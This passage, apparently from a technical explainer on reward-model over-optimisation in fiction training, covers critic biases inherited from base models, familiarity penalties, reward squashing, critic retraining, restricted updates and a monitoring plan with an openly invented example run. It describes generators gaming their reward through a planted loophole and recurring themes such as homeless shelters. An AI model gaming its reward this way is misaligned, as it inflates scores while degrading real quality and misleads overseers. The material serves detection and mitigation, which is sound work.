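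Critics trained on the same preference data can have different biases if they are built on different base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had critics score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two critics that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". Across ten critics, those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships and those based on Llama words about individual achievement. Several critics built on Gemma would probably share a bias when judging whether a protagonist is good-hearted.

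Training several large critics takes a lot of compute, so developers often let them share most of their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews such methods, including separate scoring layers on one model and averaging the parameters of several critics. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on one frozen Gemma model and found that their scores for the same text had an average variance above 4. Some of this variance may come from the arbitrary constants in scores trained on pairwise choices rather than from useful diversity. None of the ten layers can account for anything the frozen model fails to represent.

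### Penalising unfamiliar text

A critic's score is less reliable for text unlike anything in its training data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate this unfamiliarity by training a small network to predict the critic's internal representation of the generator's answers to ordinary prompts. The network's error is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. When choosing among n new answers, they subtract a multiple of the squared error from the critic's score.

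They tested this with a three-billion-parameter generator on three sets of reasoning problems: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They trained the extra network only on answers to GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Critic alone | Critic with penalty | Penalty alone |
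|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But on the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer without using the critic's scores worked best. Correct answers to mathematics problems often look alike, so familiarity is a useful guide. In one example, the answer the critic scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

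Familiarity is a worse guide to quality in fiction, because the most typical continuation of a story is often a cliché. The penalty would lower the score of an original continuation. It would also fail to penalise exploits that consist of ordinary text, such as the homelessness theme in CARP's "good" stories.

The extra network must also be limited in what it can predict. With a lightweight version, GSM8K accuracy ended at 81.8%. With a larger version that had half the prediction error, it ended at 78.4%, because the larger network had also become good at predicting unusual answers.

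### Changing the reward

Capping or squashing the reward reduces what the model gains from extreme scores. One useful method is to score both the new text and a baseline answer to the same prompt, such as a story from the reference model, and put the difference between the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward is then the critic's estimate of the probability that readers prefer the new text to the baseline.

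Suppose the baseline story scores 1, a good story scores 3 and an exploit scores 7. The good story's reward is 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881, and the exploit's is 1/(1 + exp(−6)) = 0.998. At β = 0.1, the difference of 0.117 makes the optimal generator favour the exploit by a factor of 3.2. With the raw scores, the factor would be exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Squashing doesn't change the order of the scores, so it has no effect on best-of-n. GRPO partly undoes squashing by dividing by the group's standard deviation. A hard cap does affect best-of-n, because it creates ties. If all texts above the 95th percentile are tied and the program picks among them at random, no text can become more than 20 times as probable, however large n is. But an exploit that reaches the cap still gets as much reward as an excellent story. Comparing stories with a baseline works well only if the baseline is good. If it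 is poor, almost every story gets a reward close to 1, so improving a story barely raises its reward.

Adding separate terms for fluency and length can discourage particular faults, but a weighted sum lets a gain on one term offset a loss on another. Requiring a minimum fluency score before giving any reward prevents this trade, but then the generator only has to pass the minimum.

Each new term added to the reward is also another imperfect measure. A fluency term based on a language model's probabilities can favour repetition, as in the translation model that kept writing "Mallorca!". A length penalty can remove useful detail, or the hedging that shows uncertainty. Lambert says that developers of two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added length corrections after long answers had inflated models' scores. He also says that users often prefer longer answers because they seem more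 thorough, so a correction that removes the whole effect of length may also discount some real quality.

### Retraining the critic

Fresh human labels on the generator's current outputs can provide far more information about the texts the critic now has to score than earlier labels did. While a feature that the critic scores too highly is rare, labels on random pairs almost never show whether readers like it. Once half of the generator's texts have the feature, about 250 of 500 random pairs contain exactly one text with it, and each of these pairs lets readers compare a text that has the feature with one that doesn't.

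If the feature spreads to 99% of texts, the number falls to about 10. It is therefore better to collect labels while a feature is still spreading, or to pair current outputs with outputs from the reference model. Keeping older labels in the training data also matters, because without them the retrained critic may become less accurate on ordinary text.

A few thousand new labels may not remove the word preferences a critic inherits from its base model. Christian and colleagues trained critics from Llama and Gemma on identical data and found that the difference in their word preferences narrowed early in training, then levelled off. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even with that much data, critics based on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from both. These were general preference labels, so fewer might be needed if they targeted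 a known fault.

In adversarial training, researchers deliberately search for such faults by looking for texts that score highly but that people reject. They add these texts to the training data as bad examples, retrain the critic, and repeat the search. Similar training reduced but did not eliminate the faults in the captioning model that repeated words and the judges that accepted empty answers. Yu and colleagues point out that listing every possible exploit is intractable. After each round, the generator can still learn to exploit an error that the search missed.

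There is only weak evidence that disagreement between critics is a good way to choose which texts people should label. Afrin and Shihab tested the method in only three training runs, with inconclusive results, and they cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which it did no better than random selection. For over-optimisation, labelling the highest-scoring outputs as well as a random sample makes more sense, because high-scoring texts include the errors that training reinforces.

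### Restricting the updates

Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and limits the directions in which training can move the generator's parameters. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train a model briefly on clean examples and find the few directions that account for most of the change in each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along these directions.

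The test used mathematics problems with a planted loophole that let a three-billion-parameter model earn rewards without solving them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model used the loophole to reach a proxy reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
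| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Best of two other ways of stabilising updates | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The restriction prevented a complete collapse, but the highest true reward it reached was only 0.036 above the peak of ordinary training. Someone who could measure true reward and stopped ordinary training at that peak would have got most of the benefit without the restriction. The restriction is useful mainly because it gives the experimenter more time to notice a problem.

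This approach may only delay the gaming. With five or ten directions, the model avoided the loophole until about step 200. If the reported batch size counts answers, two passes take about 190 steps, so the table ends just before that point. With a single direction, the model didn't reach the same level of exploitation within 400 steps.

This preliminary workshop paper is about mathematics and didn't test preference-guided prose. It is also easier to separate a planted loophole from real problem-solving than to separate a habit such as overusing funerals from sad writing, because the directions that make stories sadder may be the same ones that add funerals. The method also needs clean examples. If an experimenter's sad stories are mostly about funerals, the trusted directions will include that bias.

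### Detecting a problem during training

The simplest automatic check is to score the generator with a second preference model that was not used to train it. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. It then trained a generator using one model and scored the generator's output with both. A growing gap between the two scores shows that the generator is exploiting errors specific to the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both preference models came from models with the same pretraining data, so the gap may understate the problem.

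Their own results support this concern. During reinforcement learning, scores from a critic trained on the same preference data as the reward critics fell less than scores from a general language model that had never seen those data. The held-out critic should therefore differ from the reward critics in base model and training data, and preferably in type. For example, a language-model judge could check a generator trained with a similarity score as its reward.

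An independent critic can still be a poor measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out critics from different model families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of them must have measured the quality of open-ended answers poorly. One should check a held-out critic against people's choices between stories before using it for fiction.

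Comparing the words in high- and low-scoring outputs can show what the critic is rewarding, as OpenAI's audit did for "goblin". Suppose a generator writes 16 stories for each of 200 prompts, and the top four are compared with the bottom four for each prompt. If "shelter" appears in 56 of the 800 high-scoring stories and 16 of the 800 low-scoring ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller gaps need more care, because testing 5,000 words at the usual 5% level would flag about 250 by chance. Searching a critic's vocabulary, as Christian and colleagues did, can reveal some high-scoring words before training, but a word that scores well as a one-word answer may not score well in a story.

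Variety needs a separate check. One measure that is easy to track is the effective number of plots, which is 1 divided by the probability that two stories for the same prompt share a plot. If that probability is 0.025, the effective number is 1/0.025 = 40, so the generator has as much variety as if it chose among 40 equally common plots. If the probability rises to 0.10, the effective number falls to 10.

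People must still read the outputs periodically, without knowing which version wrote them or how the critics scored them. Testers of the GPT-4o update sensed a problem that the metrics missed, so readers should also be able to report problems that the prepared questions don't cover.

### A monitoring plan for a good-hearted protagonist

Suppose the stated preference is "the protagonist is good-hearted". Before training, the experimenter sets aside a critic with a different base model, checks that it agrees with readers on stories from the reference model, and reserves two sets of prompts. During training, the experimenter saves a version of the generator every 2 nats, up to a budget of 10.

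At each of these five points, readers compare 300 pairs of stories from the new version and the current benchmark, which is initially the reference model. One group chooses the kinder protagonist in each pair, and another group chooses the story they would rather read. The experimenter also records the held-out critic's score, runs the word comparison and estimates the effective number of plots. The decisions follow a rule written in advance:

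- If readers would rather read the benchmark's story in at least 171 of 300 pairs, stop and return to the benchmark.
- If the effective number of plots falls below half the reference model's, stop and return to the benchmark.
- Otherwise, if readers find the new version's protagonist kinder in at least 171 pairs, it becomes the benchmark.
- If two versions in a row fail to become the benchmark, or the run reaches 10 nats, stop and keep the benchmark.
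- If the held-out critic's score falls or the word comparison flags a new habit, pause training and have people read those stories before continuing.

If the benchmark and the version being checked were equally good, the benchmark would win 171 or more of 300 pairs only about 0.9% of the time. Five checks therefore have less than a 5% chance of stopping the run when quality hasn't declined. If readers truly preferred the benchmark's stories 60% of the time, one check would have an 87% chance of detecting the decline. If they preferred them 55% of the time, the chance would be only 26%.

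An invented run might look like this:

| KL (nats) | Reward critic | Held-out critic | New protagonist kinder | Would rather read the benchmark | Effective number of plots | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – | 40 | Initial benchmark |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 190 | 140 | 38 | New benchmark |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 178 | 148 | 33 | New benchmark |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 156 | 163 | 27 | Keep the 4-nat version, continue |
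| 8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 149 | 176 | 22 | Stop, return to the 4-nat version |

The reward critic's score rises throughout, so it gives no reason to stop. By 6 nats, the held-out critic's score has stopped rising. Suppose the word comparison also flags "shelter". The experimenter reads the flagged stories and finds that many mention a homeless shelter but only some contain a kind act. The experimenter could collect labels on these stories and retrain the reward critic, but in this example the run continues unchanged, and at 8 nats readers clearly prefer the earlier version.

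Small losses of quality could still have accumulated as the benchmark changed, so the experimenter compares the 4-nat version directly with the reference model, using the second set of prompts and new readers. With 1,000 pairs for each question, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect most losses the earlier checks would have missed.
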